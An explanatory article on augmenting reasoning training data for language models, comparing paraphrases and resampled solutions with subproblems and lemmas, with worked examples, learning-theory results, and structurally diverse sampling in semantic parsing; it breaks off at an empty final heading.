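# Augmenting reasoning data with subproblems and lemmas instead of paraphrases

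## Ways to enlarge a set of reasoning problems

Language models learn multi-step reasoning partly from collections of solved problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Good problems are slow and expensive to write by hand, so researchers make new examples from existing ones, which is called data augmentation. One main form keeps each problem whole and adds rewordings of the question or additional full solutions. The other splits solutions into parts and adds those as examples. The parts can be subproblems, which are smaller questions with checkable answers, or lemmas or subgoals, which are intermediate statements established in proving a theorem. The choice between the two forms reflects a disagreement about why models fail on unfamiliar problems. A model may have seen too few phrasings of such a question, or it may never have learned a step that the answer needs.

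### How models learn from solved problems

A reasoning example usually consists of a question, a worked solution and a final answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on full solutions, but 5.2% after training to give only the final answer.

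In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model already trained on general text is trained further on questions with solutions. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token (a word or part of one) in the solution, given the question and the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate faulty steps as well as sound ones.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only questions with known answers, not worked solutions. The model writes its own attempts, and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In earlier reinforcement learning for language models, the rewards came from a second model trained on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces the change to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and to the open training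 recipe Tulu 3.

The standard RLVR method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of attempts at the same question and scores each one against the others. The score of attempt i, its advantage, is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose one attempt out of eight succeeds. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training makes the successful attempt more likely and the failed ones slightly less likely. With four successes out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harder Is Better* that the absolute advantages in a group of G attempts add up to 2G√(p(1−p)), where p is the share of successes. The total is 8 when half of eight attempts succeed, about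 5.3 when one does, and zero when none does, so the model learns nothing from a question it always fails. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a related weakness in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, which is that an attempt that goes wrong at the last step gets the same score as one that goes wrong at the first.

In expert iteration, a model attempts many problems, a checker keeps the correct solutions, the model trains on them with SFT, and the cycle repeats. This suits theorem proving because Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, can check the attempts without human help. *MPS-Prover* (2025) describes 26 such rounds, which produced proofs of more than 30,000 theorems. Those proofs yielded about 6 million training pairs, each consisting of a proof state and the step taken there. The loop also works for other goals, such as shortening proofs.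 In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a model attempts four simplifications of each proof, and the training data consist of those that Lean accepts and that are at least a fifth shorter than the original.

Many studies measure the result with pass@k, which *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) defines as the probability of at least one correct answer within k samples. Experimenters usually estimate it by sampling more than k attempts, counting the correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of attempts, c is the number correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of 64 attempts is correct, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@32 is 50%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve it at all.

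### One question and seven variants

*MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) made 395,000 training examples out of roughly 15,000 problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. One of its questions is simple enough to illustrate every operation. James buys 5 packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound. How much does he pay? The packs weigh 5 × 4 = 20 pounds, so he pays 20 × $5.50 = $110.

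A paraphrase might read, "James takes home five 4-pound packs of beef priced at $5.50 per pound. What was his bill?" The mathematics and the answer stay the same.

Resampling keeps the question unchanged and uses a model to generate more solutions, with some randomness in the output so that they differ. Many will contain the same steps in different words, first 20 pounds and then $110. One may instead start with the cost of a pack, 4 × $5.50 = $22, and multiply by five to get $110.

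A version with new numbers could have 7 packs of 3 pounds at $6 a pound, which makes 21 pounds and $126. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this by having a language model turn a problem into a question template with blanks, a generator that fills the blanks with sensible values, and a program that computes the answer. For the beef question, the program would multiply the three numbers. VeRA is mainly meant to renew worn-out tests, but the same programs can produce training data.

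Yu and colleagues create a backward question by hiding one of the numbers in a problem and stating its answer. For example, James buys x packs of 4 pounds each at $5.50 a pound and pays $110. What is x? The total price is 5.50 × 4x = 22x, and setting 22x equal to 110 gives x = 5.

The first subproblem is "Five packs of beef weigh 4 pounds each. How much do they weigh together?" and its answer is 20 pounds. The second is "Beef costs $5.50 a pound. What do 20 pounds cost?" and its answer is $110. Jiang and colleagues have a language model write such questions from a reference solution. Each question must be self-contained and have a single checkable answer, and the series must run from easy to hard. Their last subproblem is always the original question, so their second question here would be James's full problem.

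The second subproblem also has a version with the first result as a premise. It keeps the whole story of James and his packs, adds that the packs weigh 20 pounds in all, and asks for the total price. Only one multiplication remains, but the model has to pick 20 and 5.50 out of four numbers. This is similar to a prover using an assumed lemma to prove a theorem.

| Version | Steps it adds | Combinations it adds |
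|---|---|---|
| Original question | total weight from packs; bill from weight | weight, then bill |
| Paraphrase | none | none |
| Resampled solution, by way of $22 a pack | price of one pack; bill from packs | pack price, then bill |
| New numbers | none, apart from fresh arithmetic (7 × 3, 21 × 6) | none |
| Backward question | solving for an unknown | weight and bill in terms of x, then solving |
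| First subproblem | none (total weight, on its own) | none |
| Second subproblem | none (bill from weight, on its own) | none |
| Second subproblem with the premise | picking out a supplied result | supplied weight, then bill |

The two bare subproblems add no new steps, because the original solution already contains both. They do make each step a separate problem with its own answer to check. Subproblems widen the range of steps only where the training set has no usable solution to the larger problem, or where they come from problems outside the set. In RLVR, which starts without solutions, a model can earn a reward for the 20-pound question even if it never gets as far as $110.

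### Surface diversity and structural coverage

Paraphrasing a problem or changing its numbers increases surface diversity, meaning variety in wording, names, numbers or topic. Researchers often ask for this. For example, a prompt in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) requests five new problems with different contexts, numbers and names but the same underlying logic. When Cobbe and colleagues wrote GSM8K, they instead avoided problems that differ only in superficial details, because near-copies make a test score less informative.

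Structural coverage is the share of the steps needed for a target set of problems, and of the ways of combining those steps, that appears in the training set. Suppose the target is a family of shopping problems that call for five steps: total weight, bill from weight, price of a pack, bill from packs, and solving for an unknown. James's original question covers the first two. A thousand paraphrases of it, each with the original solution, still cover only those two. The one resampled solution that uses the pack price adds the next two, and the backward question adds the fifth.

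*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) formalizes this by treating each solution as a path through a graph whose edges are single transitions from one piece of context to the next. The training set covers a path when every edge on it occurs somewhere in the samples, even if no single sample contains the whole path. For example, one sample that goes from packs to pounds and another that goes from pounds to dollars could together cover James's solution, as long as the pounds look the same in both.

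The steps in a problem can also vary independently of how they are combined. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) treats these as two factors. Module coverage concerns the component operations, and composition equivalence concerns whether the training and test sets share equivalent combinations. James's two routes to $110 are equivalent in this sense, since (5 × 4) × 5.50 and 5 × (4 × 5.50) are the same product. It would take an experiment to show whether a model that has learned one route can use the other without being trained on it.

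The surface and structural groups overlap. A backward question is a rewrite of an existing question, and Yu and colleagues class it with their rephrasings as "question bootstrapping", but it brings in algebra that the original did not use. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into new answers, rephrased questions and new questions, and requires a new question to have a different final answer. By that rule, the backward question and the 20-pound subproblem are both new questions, in the same class as the version about 7 packs at $6.

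A reformulated question can also keep its answer while its structure changes. Dai and colleagues require the answer to stay the same, but one of their methods replaces a number with a small problem. For example, James might buy "as many packs as there are prime numbers below 12". The bill is still $110, but the solver now has to count primes first. Cheng and colleagues make a better distinction, between versions that keep the computation and versions that modify it. If James hands back one pack before he pays, the wording barely changes, but the program that computes the answer needs another operation.

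The blurring also affects measurement. Yu and colleagues measure variety with a "diversity gain". A separate model turns every example into a vector, and the gain is the average squared distance from each new example to its nearest neighbour in the old data. Backward questions score higher than rephrasings, and accuracy rose along with the score. But backward questions differ from the old data in both their wording and their steps, so either difference could explain the improvement.

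### What the operations cost and how to check them

Chan and colleagues count one language model query for a resampled solution and two for either a rephrased or a new question, one to write the question and one to solve it. A paraphrase does not need the second query if it reuses the original's solution, and RLVR does not need it as long as the answer stays the same.

Comparing a resampled solution's last number with the known answer is an easy check but a weak one. A solution could assert that each pack weighs 22 pounds, multiply by five, and pass with 110. Cobbe and colleagues warned in 2021 that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the correct answer. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) addresses this by generating alternative solutions through symbolic transformations and having a solver verify every intermediate step. The method requires problems that have a symbolic form.

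Yu and colleagues filtered paraphrases by having GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, solve each reworded question and keeping it if the answer matched the original's. The model solved 76.3% of the rewordings and 80.7% of the original questions, so most rewordings probably preserved the problem. But the filter cannot distinguish a badly reworded question from a failed attempt at a sound one, so it will also discard some sound rewordings of hard problems. It is unclear how much such filtering helps. On Spider, a set of questions to translate into database queries, Chan and colleagues found no significant improvement from removing wrong answers, though the model that wrote the solutions failed on only about a tenth of the questions.

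Changing the numbers in a problem costs most at the start, when the program that generates new versions is written. Cheng and colleagues spent about $100 on programs for all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, or under 8 cents each, and about $11 a problem for AIME, a hard American high-school competition. Each further version then requires only running the program. To pass the check, a program must return the known answer when given the original numbers, and experts who audited 209 new versions of competition problems found no errors. This check doesn't work when the computation itself is changed, because the modified problem has no known answer. For those problems, the first audit passed 75.4% of candidates, and repairs raised the usable share to 95.1%.

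A backward question hides a number from the original problem and asks for it, so the answer is already known. This is not the case for wholly new problems. In *ScaleDiff*, Pei, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write difficult problems and kept 1.15 million of them, with solutions from a second model. They removed repetitive and rambling solutions, as well as problems that the model they planned to train could already answer, but did not establish whether each problem was correct or solvable.

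Creating subproblems requires a reference solution and a query to a model that splits it up. In Jiang and colleagues' procedure, this model also writes the intermediate answers, so only the last answer in each series comes from the original dataset. Under their scoring, an ambiguous subproblem blocks credit for every subproblem after it.

Lemmas in Lean have the strictest check, though Lean verifies only the proof, not whether the formal statement is useful. Finding the proofs takes a lot of compute. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (2025) reports about 3 million formalized problems and some 10 million searches in each round of expert iteration.

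Because the prices differ so much, the number of added examples is a poor basis for comparison. The 20-pound subproblem is also shorter than James's full solution, so training on a thousand examples like it takes less compute than training on a thousand full solutions. The ranking of methods can also change with the budget. Starting from 100 problems, Chan and colleagues found that resampled solutions gave the best return up to somewhere between 27 and 51 queries per original problem, and that new questions did better beyond that. A fair experiment would fix the total budget for generating, checking and training, vary only the kind of example added, and test on problems that are not near-copies of the training data.

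## What theory says about learning a task from its steps

A model may have learned to find the total weight of several packs, and separately to price a given weight, without ever seeing James's whole problem. Some theorems give conditions under which it should still solve that problem. Others put bounds on how much a model can learn from rewordings of a single problem. All of these theorems describe simplified versions of training, so whether they hold in practice depends largely on whether real data meet their assumptions.

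### Risk along a chain of steps

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) studies a model that writes out its reasoning step by step. At each step, the model reads its current text, called the state, and writes the next k tokens. The new tokens join the end of the state and the oldest k drop out before the next step. The output of step T is the answer. James's problem has T = 2. The model writes "20 pounds" from the question, then writes "$110" from the question plus "20 pounds".

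The model is trained only on single steps, with n examples for each of the T steps. Each example pairs a correct state with the correct next piece of text. The training data include no complete solution to the target problem, and they never pair the problem with its final answer. The examples for different steps can come from unrelated sources. For instance, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German would have to translate English into German by way of French.

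The measure of error is risk, the average loss on new examples. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, capped at a value B. Let Rᵢ be the risk at step i when the model starts from a correct state, and let R be the risk on the final answer when the model works through the whole chain alone. Then

R ≤ (B·k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

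The factor in front depends on the cap and on the length of a step, but not on the number of steps.

The proof follows the chain up to the first mistake. The model always writes its most probable token, so until it makes a mistake, its state is identical to the correct one. Its chance of first going wrong at step i is therefore no higher than its chance of going wrong there from a correct state. When the most probable token is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that token is at least log 2, or about 0.69, and the average loss over the step's k tokens is at least (log 2)/k. A low risk at a step therefore implies few mistakes there, and adding up the chances of a mistake over all the steps gives the bound.

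The sum still grows with the length of the chain. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, a ten-step chain fails at most 10% of the time and a fifty-step chain at most 50%. If the mistakes are independent and the model never repairs them, the chains fail 9.6% and 39.5% of the time. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which one wrong token corrupts every later state. The risk of failure on that task grows in proportion to the sum of the step risks, so a better proof could not remove the growth from the bound. The bound is too pessimistic for a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes.

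The bound also shows why structural coverage has to be nearly complete. Suppose a chain needs five steps, and the model fails at each of four steps 1% of the time and at the fifth half the time because the training set lacks it. If mistakes are independent, the chain succeeds 48% of the time, and more examples of the other four steps can raise that to at most 50%.

The theorem shows only that learning from single steps can be enough. It gives no reason to split up complete solutions, which present each step in the exact state where the model will need it.

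Also, since the final loss can never exceed B, the bound is informative only if the step risks add up to less than (log 2)/k. For five steps of ten tokens each, the average risk per step must be below 0.014, which corresponds to a probability of about 98.6% on each correct token.

### How many examples each step needs

A developer can't observe the step risks directly, only the average loss on n training examples per step. That average underestimates the risk because the model was fitted to the same examples. Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting error, summed over the chain, is of order √(T/n).

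The square root comes from using one predictor for every step. An average over n examples is typically off by about 1/√n. If each step had its own predictor, each would fit the chance quirks of its own sample, and the T errors could add up to about T/√n. A shared predictor has to fit all nT examples, so its average loss over the pooled sample is off by about 1/√(nT). Multiplying by T to get the total over all steps gives T/√(nT) = √(T/n). Ignoring constants, 16 steps with 10,000 examples each give an error of 0.16 for separate predictors and 0.04 for a shared one. A matching lower bound shows that, in general, a learner that only minimizes its training loss cannot do better than √(T/n) when T is at most n.

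This comparison holds the number of examples per step fixed. If the total number of examples N = nT is fixed instead, a longer chain leaves fewer examples for each step, and the term becomes T/√N, which doubles when the chain length doubles. The constants are also large. In the version for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the term includes the square root of the number of trainable parameters. With billions of parameters and a few thousand examples, the bound exceeds any possible loss. It describes how error scales but is too loose to predict accuracy.

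Another term accounts for differences between the training steps and the target problem's steps. For each step, the discrepancy is the largest difference, over all predictors the model could learn, between risk on the target's states and risk on the training states. The T discrepancies appear in the bracket with the other terms and, unlike the estimation error, do not shrink as n grows.

The bare second subproblem about James shows how such a gap arises. It contains only two numbers, $5.50 and 20 pounds, while the same step in the full solution follows a story with other numbers in it. A predictor that multiplies the only two numbers present would have almost no loss on bare subproblems, but it would have no way to choose among the numbers in the full solution. Adding more bare subproblems would not expose this fault. The version with the 20 pounds as a premise is closer to the context in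 which the model must carry out the step, so theory gives a reason to prefer it.

The argument also requires each state to contain what the next step needs. If the price per pound is missing, or an earlier line gives "20" without recording that it is a weight, even a perfect predictor cannot determine what to do next. In experiments with operations on strings of symbols, Liang and colleagues found that performance on long chains dropped when the written steps no longer listed the remaining operations. People who write subproblems often shorten the context to make each question self-contained, and they can easily cut something the step depends on.

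### Tasks that need intermediate answers

The bound on risk assumes that the model can learn each step, but it doesn't address whether the model could learn the whole task without the steps. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that for some tasks the model could not learn the whole task without them. Each of their training examples contains the input, the correct intermediate results in order, and the answer. Because these examples are worked solutions, the result supports showing a model the steps, whether or not they are turned into separate problems.

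Their main example is parity over a hidden subset. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among d/2 particular positions is odd or even. The learner does not know which positions count. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million possible subsets of 16. A learner that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. Gradient descent, which improves a model by small adjustments, therefore gets no signal about which adjustments help.

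The intermediate results are the parities of pairs of hidden positions, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. Each depends on only two earlier values. To learn the first one, a learner can test each of the 496 possible pairs of positions against the label. Wies and colleagues proved that with these labels a simple recurrent network reaches any desired error rate after a number of updates that is polynomial in d. Without them, gradient descent does little better than guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

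They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model. A model learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing about the task after more than 2 million training steps. The negative theorem applies only to gradient descent on the full set of inputs. Other researchers have shown that a network trained on random samples can learn parities if it starts from specially constructed weights.

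The positive result extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates, each reading a fixed number of earlier values, can compute any such function, and each gate's output can serve as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from inputs and answers alone.

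Someone has to know the circuit to write the labels. For the parity task, that means knowing the hidden positions, which already solves the problem. For mathematical problems, this knowledge comes from a reference solution, so the theorem has little bearing on problems that nobody has solved. The theorem also relies on very fine steps. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number of labels would give the same advantage as a number that grows with d. Splitting a competition problem into four subproblems is much coarser than labelling every gate, and no theorem here establishes that four is enough.

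### Hard problems that give GRPO almost no gradient

Reinforcement learning meets a similar obstacle on hard problems, since a model learns nothing under GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With a success rate of 0.01 and eight attempts, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is about 7.7%, so more than nine groups in ten are wasted. For a subproblem that the model solves half the time, the probability is 1 − 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 99%.

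| Success rate | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Groups of 4 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 3.9% |

A subproblem that the model nearly always solves is as wasteful as one that it nearly always fails. Jiang and colleagues give a model all the subproblems of a hard problem in one prompt, but they use that prompt for only half of each group of eight, so the column for groups of four is relevant.

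Jiang and colleagues turn this observation into two theorems. Each attempt pushes the model's parameters in some direction, with a strength that depends on its advantage. A matrix collects the average squared push along every direction, and its smallest eigenvalue measures the training signal in the direction where it is weakest. The first theorem states that if the success rate is below δ, this eigenvalue is at most G(G − 1)·b²·δ, where b is the largest possible size of a push before the advantage scales it. This bound shrinks to zero in proportion to δ, and they call the region where the signal vanishes a gradient dead zone.

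The second theorem concerns a series of K subproblems that ends with the original problem. Suppose the model's success rate on each of the earlier ones lies between p* and 1 − p*. Then the smallest eigenvalue for the series is at least

(1/K) × (1 − p*^G − (1 − p*)^G) × σ²

Here σ² is an assumed minimum for the average squared push in any direction, before the advantage scales it, among both successes and failures. This lower bound does not depend on δ. The ratio of the signal with subproblems to the signal without them therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/δ, which suggests that subproblems could help most on the hardest problems.

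The assumption about σ², taken literally, fails for transformers. Doubling the weights that produce the values in an attention layer and halving the weights that read them leaves every output unchanged, so the gradient along that direction is zero, and so is σ². Restricting the theorem to directions that affect the output would probably fix this. The calculation of mixed groups doesn't need the assumption, and most of the practical argument depends on that calculation.

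A more serious gap is that the second theorem guarantees a gradient but not a useful one. Its proof uses only the first subproblem, so it shows that the model can learn something from the series, but that may be only how to solve the first subproblem. The ratio also grows mainly because the signal from the original problem disappears. Finally, the theorem requires the earlier subproblems to stay moderately difficult however hard the original becomes, so the remaining difficulty may end up in the last step.

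A more realistic case divides the difficulty evenly. Suppose a model solves the original problem 1% of the time, and each of four subproblems 31.6% of the time once the earlier ones are right. Jiang and colleagues credit a subproblem only if all the earlier answers are correct, so the success rates at the four positions are 31.6%, 10%, 3.2% and 1%. With groups of eight, about 95%, 57%, 23% and 8% of the groups then have mixed results at those positions. The final position gets as little signal as the original problem, and training can reach it only if progress on the earlier subproblems raises the success rate on the later ones.

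### Finding the steps without being shown them

In each of these results, the steps come from outside the model. The results show that a good decomposition helps, but not that a model would find one itself when given a new problem without its subproblems.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, in a simple case, a transformer can learn to work step by step when training rewards only a correct final answer. The task is to travel through a graph from vertex to vertex, and the transformer has a single linear layer, so it cannot solve the task without writing intermediate steps. Training converges to a procedure that follows the graph one vertex at a time and also works on longer chains than those in training.

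The proof requires enough simple examples in the training data, meaning instances that take fewer steps. As their share goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible. In this task, the last part of a long path is itself a shorter path problem, so the simple examples serve much the same purpose as subproblems. The model discovers by itself only how to repeat a step that the short examples have already made learnable.

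Graph traversal repeats one kind of step, whereas a competition problem may need an unfamiliar construction at one point and routine algebra everywhere else. The paper also reports that experiments with language models on mathematical problems agree with the theory. But its proof does not cover choosing among many possible decompositions, which is often the hard part of a competition problem.

### What rewordings can teach

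An older theory covers training on copies of an example that have been changed without affecting the answer. Most of it concerns images, since a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat. An example's orbit is the set of all versions that the permitted changes can produce, so the orbit of James's question would contain every wording of it.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, showed that training on such copies amounts to averaging over orbits. Let f be any quantity measured on an example X, such as the model's loss, and let f̄ be its average over the orbit of X. If g is a randomly chosen change, then

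Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var f(gX)]

The first term on the right is the variation between different problems, and the second is the average variation between versions of the same problem. Averaging removes the second term without changing the mean of f. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies this split to estimates of risk, where averaging leaves only the variation across orbits.

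Suppose a model has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four wordings of one problem, and 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 on four wordings of a harder one. The total variance is 0.30. Averaging over the wordings removes 0.05 of it. The other 0.25 comes from the difference in difficulty between the two problems, and adding more wordings of either would not reduce it.

Invariance to wording is still useful, because invariance can reduce the number of training examples a learner needs. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) works out by how much, using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples a learner could fit however they were labelled. The number of training examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it. For k images in n rotated versions each, a very flexible learner has a VC dimension of nk. Training on all the rotations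 reduces the relevant figure to k, because the label of one version settles the labels of the others. By analogy, 1,000 problems in 20 wordings each would count as 1,000 things to learn instead of 20,000. The paper also proves that a learner with no information about which versions are equivalent cannot get this reduction in general. Paraphrases therefore do supply information, namely that the differences between them are irrelevant.

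Paraphrases do not reduce the number of orbits. Five operations can form 15,625 different sequences of six, and each sequence is a different problem however it is worded. A learner that treats every orbit separately learns nothing about one sequence from thousands of paraphrases of another. The bound of Liang and colleagues requires accuracy on the steps but no example of each sequence. A real model lies between these two cases, because it may learn the steps from the solutions attached to paraphrased questions and reuse them in other problems.

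Rewording can also do harm. Shao and colleagues describe a classifier that separates land birds from water birds by looking only at the background. It does well on ordinary photographs, where land birds appear on land. Adding copies with the backgrounds swapped gives it contradictory labels, and it can no longer learn even the ordinary photographs. This happens only when the learner is too limited to fit the enlarged set. A large language model usually has the capacity to find a better cue than the background, and a good reason to augment is to force it to do so.

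A more likely problem for language models is that the rewordings are unlike real questions. The equation above holds if changed examples are exactly as common in the real distribution as the originals. Chen and colleagues proved that when this is only roughly true, averaging still lowers the variance but introduces a bias that depends on the distance between the distributions of original and changed examples. Paraphrases from a language model tend to share its typical phrasing, so they meet this condition only loosely. They also fit only loosely with the main theorems' assumption that changes can be reversed exactly, as rotations can. The theory does not cover a rewording that accidentally alters the problem, since this attaches the old answer to a new question.

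The discrepancy term connects the two bodies of theory. If every added subproblem has the same terse form, its states will differ from those in the middle of a long solution. Adding more subproblems of that form will not remove the difference, but rewording them to resemble those states could. Paraphrasing would then make step data more useful, although neither theory quantifies how much one more wording helps compared with one more step.

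## Choosing training examples by structure when sentences are turned into programs

By 2021, researchers in semantic parsing had begun to compare structural coverage with the number of training examples. Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a program, such as a database query. Each training example includes its program, so researchers can split the programs into parts and count which parts the training set contains. The early experiments used models that are small by today's standards. Later work mostly confirms the direction of their findings, usually with smaller gains.

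### Templates and template splits

A program's template is the program with its specific names and values replaced by their types. The examples below are simplified from a set of requests to a virtual assistant.

| Request | Program | Template |
|---|---|---|
| hotels with pets allowed | (Hotel) filter petsAllowed == true | (table) filter property operator value |
| books with ebook format | (Book) filter format == ebook | (table) filter property operator value |
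| how many people are there | count (Person) | function (table) |
| how many hotels are there | count (Hotel) | function (table) |

A random split could put the hotel filter in the training set and the book filter in the test set. The model would then only need to put new names into a familiar program. A template split, which Catherine Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed in 2018, puts all examples of a template in either the training set or the test set, so test templates never occur in training. The parts of a test template may still be familiar. For example, "How many hotels in Tokyo allow pets?" combines a count with two filters, and a model may have seen counts and filters only in separate programs.

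### Five thousand examples against a million

In *Finding needles in a haystack*, Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021) started with 1,619 requests written by people, covering 33 templates. A model trained on them produced exactly the right program for 81.2% of test requests from the same distribution, but only 20.1% of those with unseen templates.

To supplement this small set, they used a hand-built grammar that generates programs along with rather stilted requests. It gave them a pool of about 5.8 million examples, but only 251 templates, and they kept the test templates out of it. Some templates were far more common than others. Their sampling algorithm evens out the distribution:

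1. Find the template of every program and compute p(T), the share of the pool that has template T.
2. Choose a template with probability proportional to p(T)^α, where α is a setting between 0 and 1.
3. Choose one of that template's remaining examples at random and move it to the training set.
4. Repeat until the training set is large enough.

With α = 1, this is ordinary random sampling. With α = 0, every template that still has examples left is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose one template has a million examples and another has a thousand. The first is 1,000 times as likely to be drawn at α = 1 and about 32 times as likely at α = 0.5.

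Oren and colleagues trained BART, an early pretrained language model, on the sampled examples and then on the 1,619 human requests. Its accuracy on unseen templates was as follows.

| Added examples | Random sampling | Sampling evened out over templates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.8% | 27.8% |
| 5,000 | 22.2% | 41.4% |
| 10,000 | 27.6% | 39.0% |
| 120,000 | 31.8% | 43.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 37.7% | not tested |

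The 5,000 structurally diverse examples did at least as well as a million random ones. They led by 3.7 points, but results varied by about 3 points between runs, so the 200-fold difference in size matters more than the lead. On familiar templates, the small set reached 83.4% and the million random examples reached 85.0%.

The random million probably contained most of the same templates. It included about one in six examples from the pool, so even a template with only 24 examples had about a 99% chance of appearing at least once. The main difference must then have been how often the model saw each template, so the result is evidence for balance among structures at least as much as for coverage in the strict sense. The two models also succeeded on almost the same test-like templates, about 40% of those in the development set.

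In a small manual check, 30% of the errors after training on 5,000 random examples were structural, such as misplaced parentheses. After training on 5,000 diverse examples, none of the errors were structural, but 92% were mismatches between the request and the program, such as a missing filter.

### Smaller structures and two explanations

Whole templates are a poor unit for choosing examples when programs are long and varied. SM-CalFlow, a dataset of requests about calendars and colleagues, has 21,082 templates in 106,072 examples, and many templates share most of their structure. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2022), in *Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation*, therefore used smaller pieces, which they call subtrees. They represented each program as a tree, with a function's arguments as its branches, and listed every connected piece of up to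 four nodes.

The algorithm picks the most common subtree in the pool that it has not yet picked, then adds an example containing it, chosen either at random or with preference for a new template. After it has picked every subtree once, it starts again, so common structures enter the sample first without crowding out rare ones.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on a random split and a template split of each of five datasets: SM-CalFlow, ATIS (questions about flights), COVR (artificial questions about images), Overnight (questions in several domains) and Schema2QA (the source of the hotel and book requests). Subtree sampling matched or beat earlier algorithms, which spread examples over templates or over pairs of neighbouring nodes, in nine of the ten settings. Spreading examples over whole templates worked better on the template split of Schema2QA, because Schema2QA has only 139 templates.

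Structurally diverse sampling also beat random sampling in nine of the ten settings, this time with the random split of SM-CalFlow as the exception. On most template splits, it needed about half as many examples to reach the same accuracy, far short of the 200-fold reduction in the earlier experiment. Repetition in the pool cannot fully explain the gap, since diverse sampling also needed about half as many examples on Schema2QA, which has about 11,000 examples per template. Another reason is that random sampling had nearly stopped helping in the earlier experiment. Going from 500,000 to a million random examples added only 1.9 points, and when accuracy rises that slowly, random sampling needs a very large number of extra examples to close even a small gap.

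Gupta and colleagues give two explanations for the benefit. First, a diverse sample contains more distinct subtrees than a random sample of the same size, especially rare ones. Second, diversity weakens spurious correlations. If every training request that filters books by rating also filters them by number of pages, a model may learn to write both filters even when a request requires only one.

They measured such correlations with mutual information, which is how much the presence of one subtree reveals about the presence of another. For subtrees s and t,

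MI(s, t) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where a and b record whether s and t are present, and the sum runs over the four combinations. If each subtree occurs in half the examples and they always occur together, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they occur independently, it is zero. Averaged over all pairs, it was lower in diverse samples than in random ones. Training sets with lower averages also tended to give higher accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.83 on three datasets.

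This does not separate the two explanations, because adding rare subtrees automatically lowers the average. A subtree that occurs in one of 300 examples can have at most about 0.03 bits of mutual information with any other. A clean test would keep the set of subtrees fixed and change only how often they occur together. The comparison between 5,000 and a million examples comes closer, because it probably changed the balance more than the coverage.

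Individual test questions give better evidence for coverage. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, predicted that a question would be hard if its program contained a piece of two to four nodes that was absent from training, unless training included a similar piece. Given one question that models usually solved and one they usually failed, the best version of this rule identified the harder one 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset. Ranking by program length did about as well as chance.

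### What later models changed

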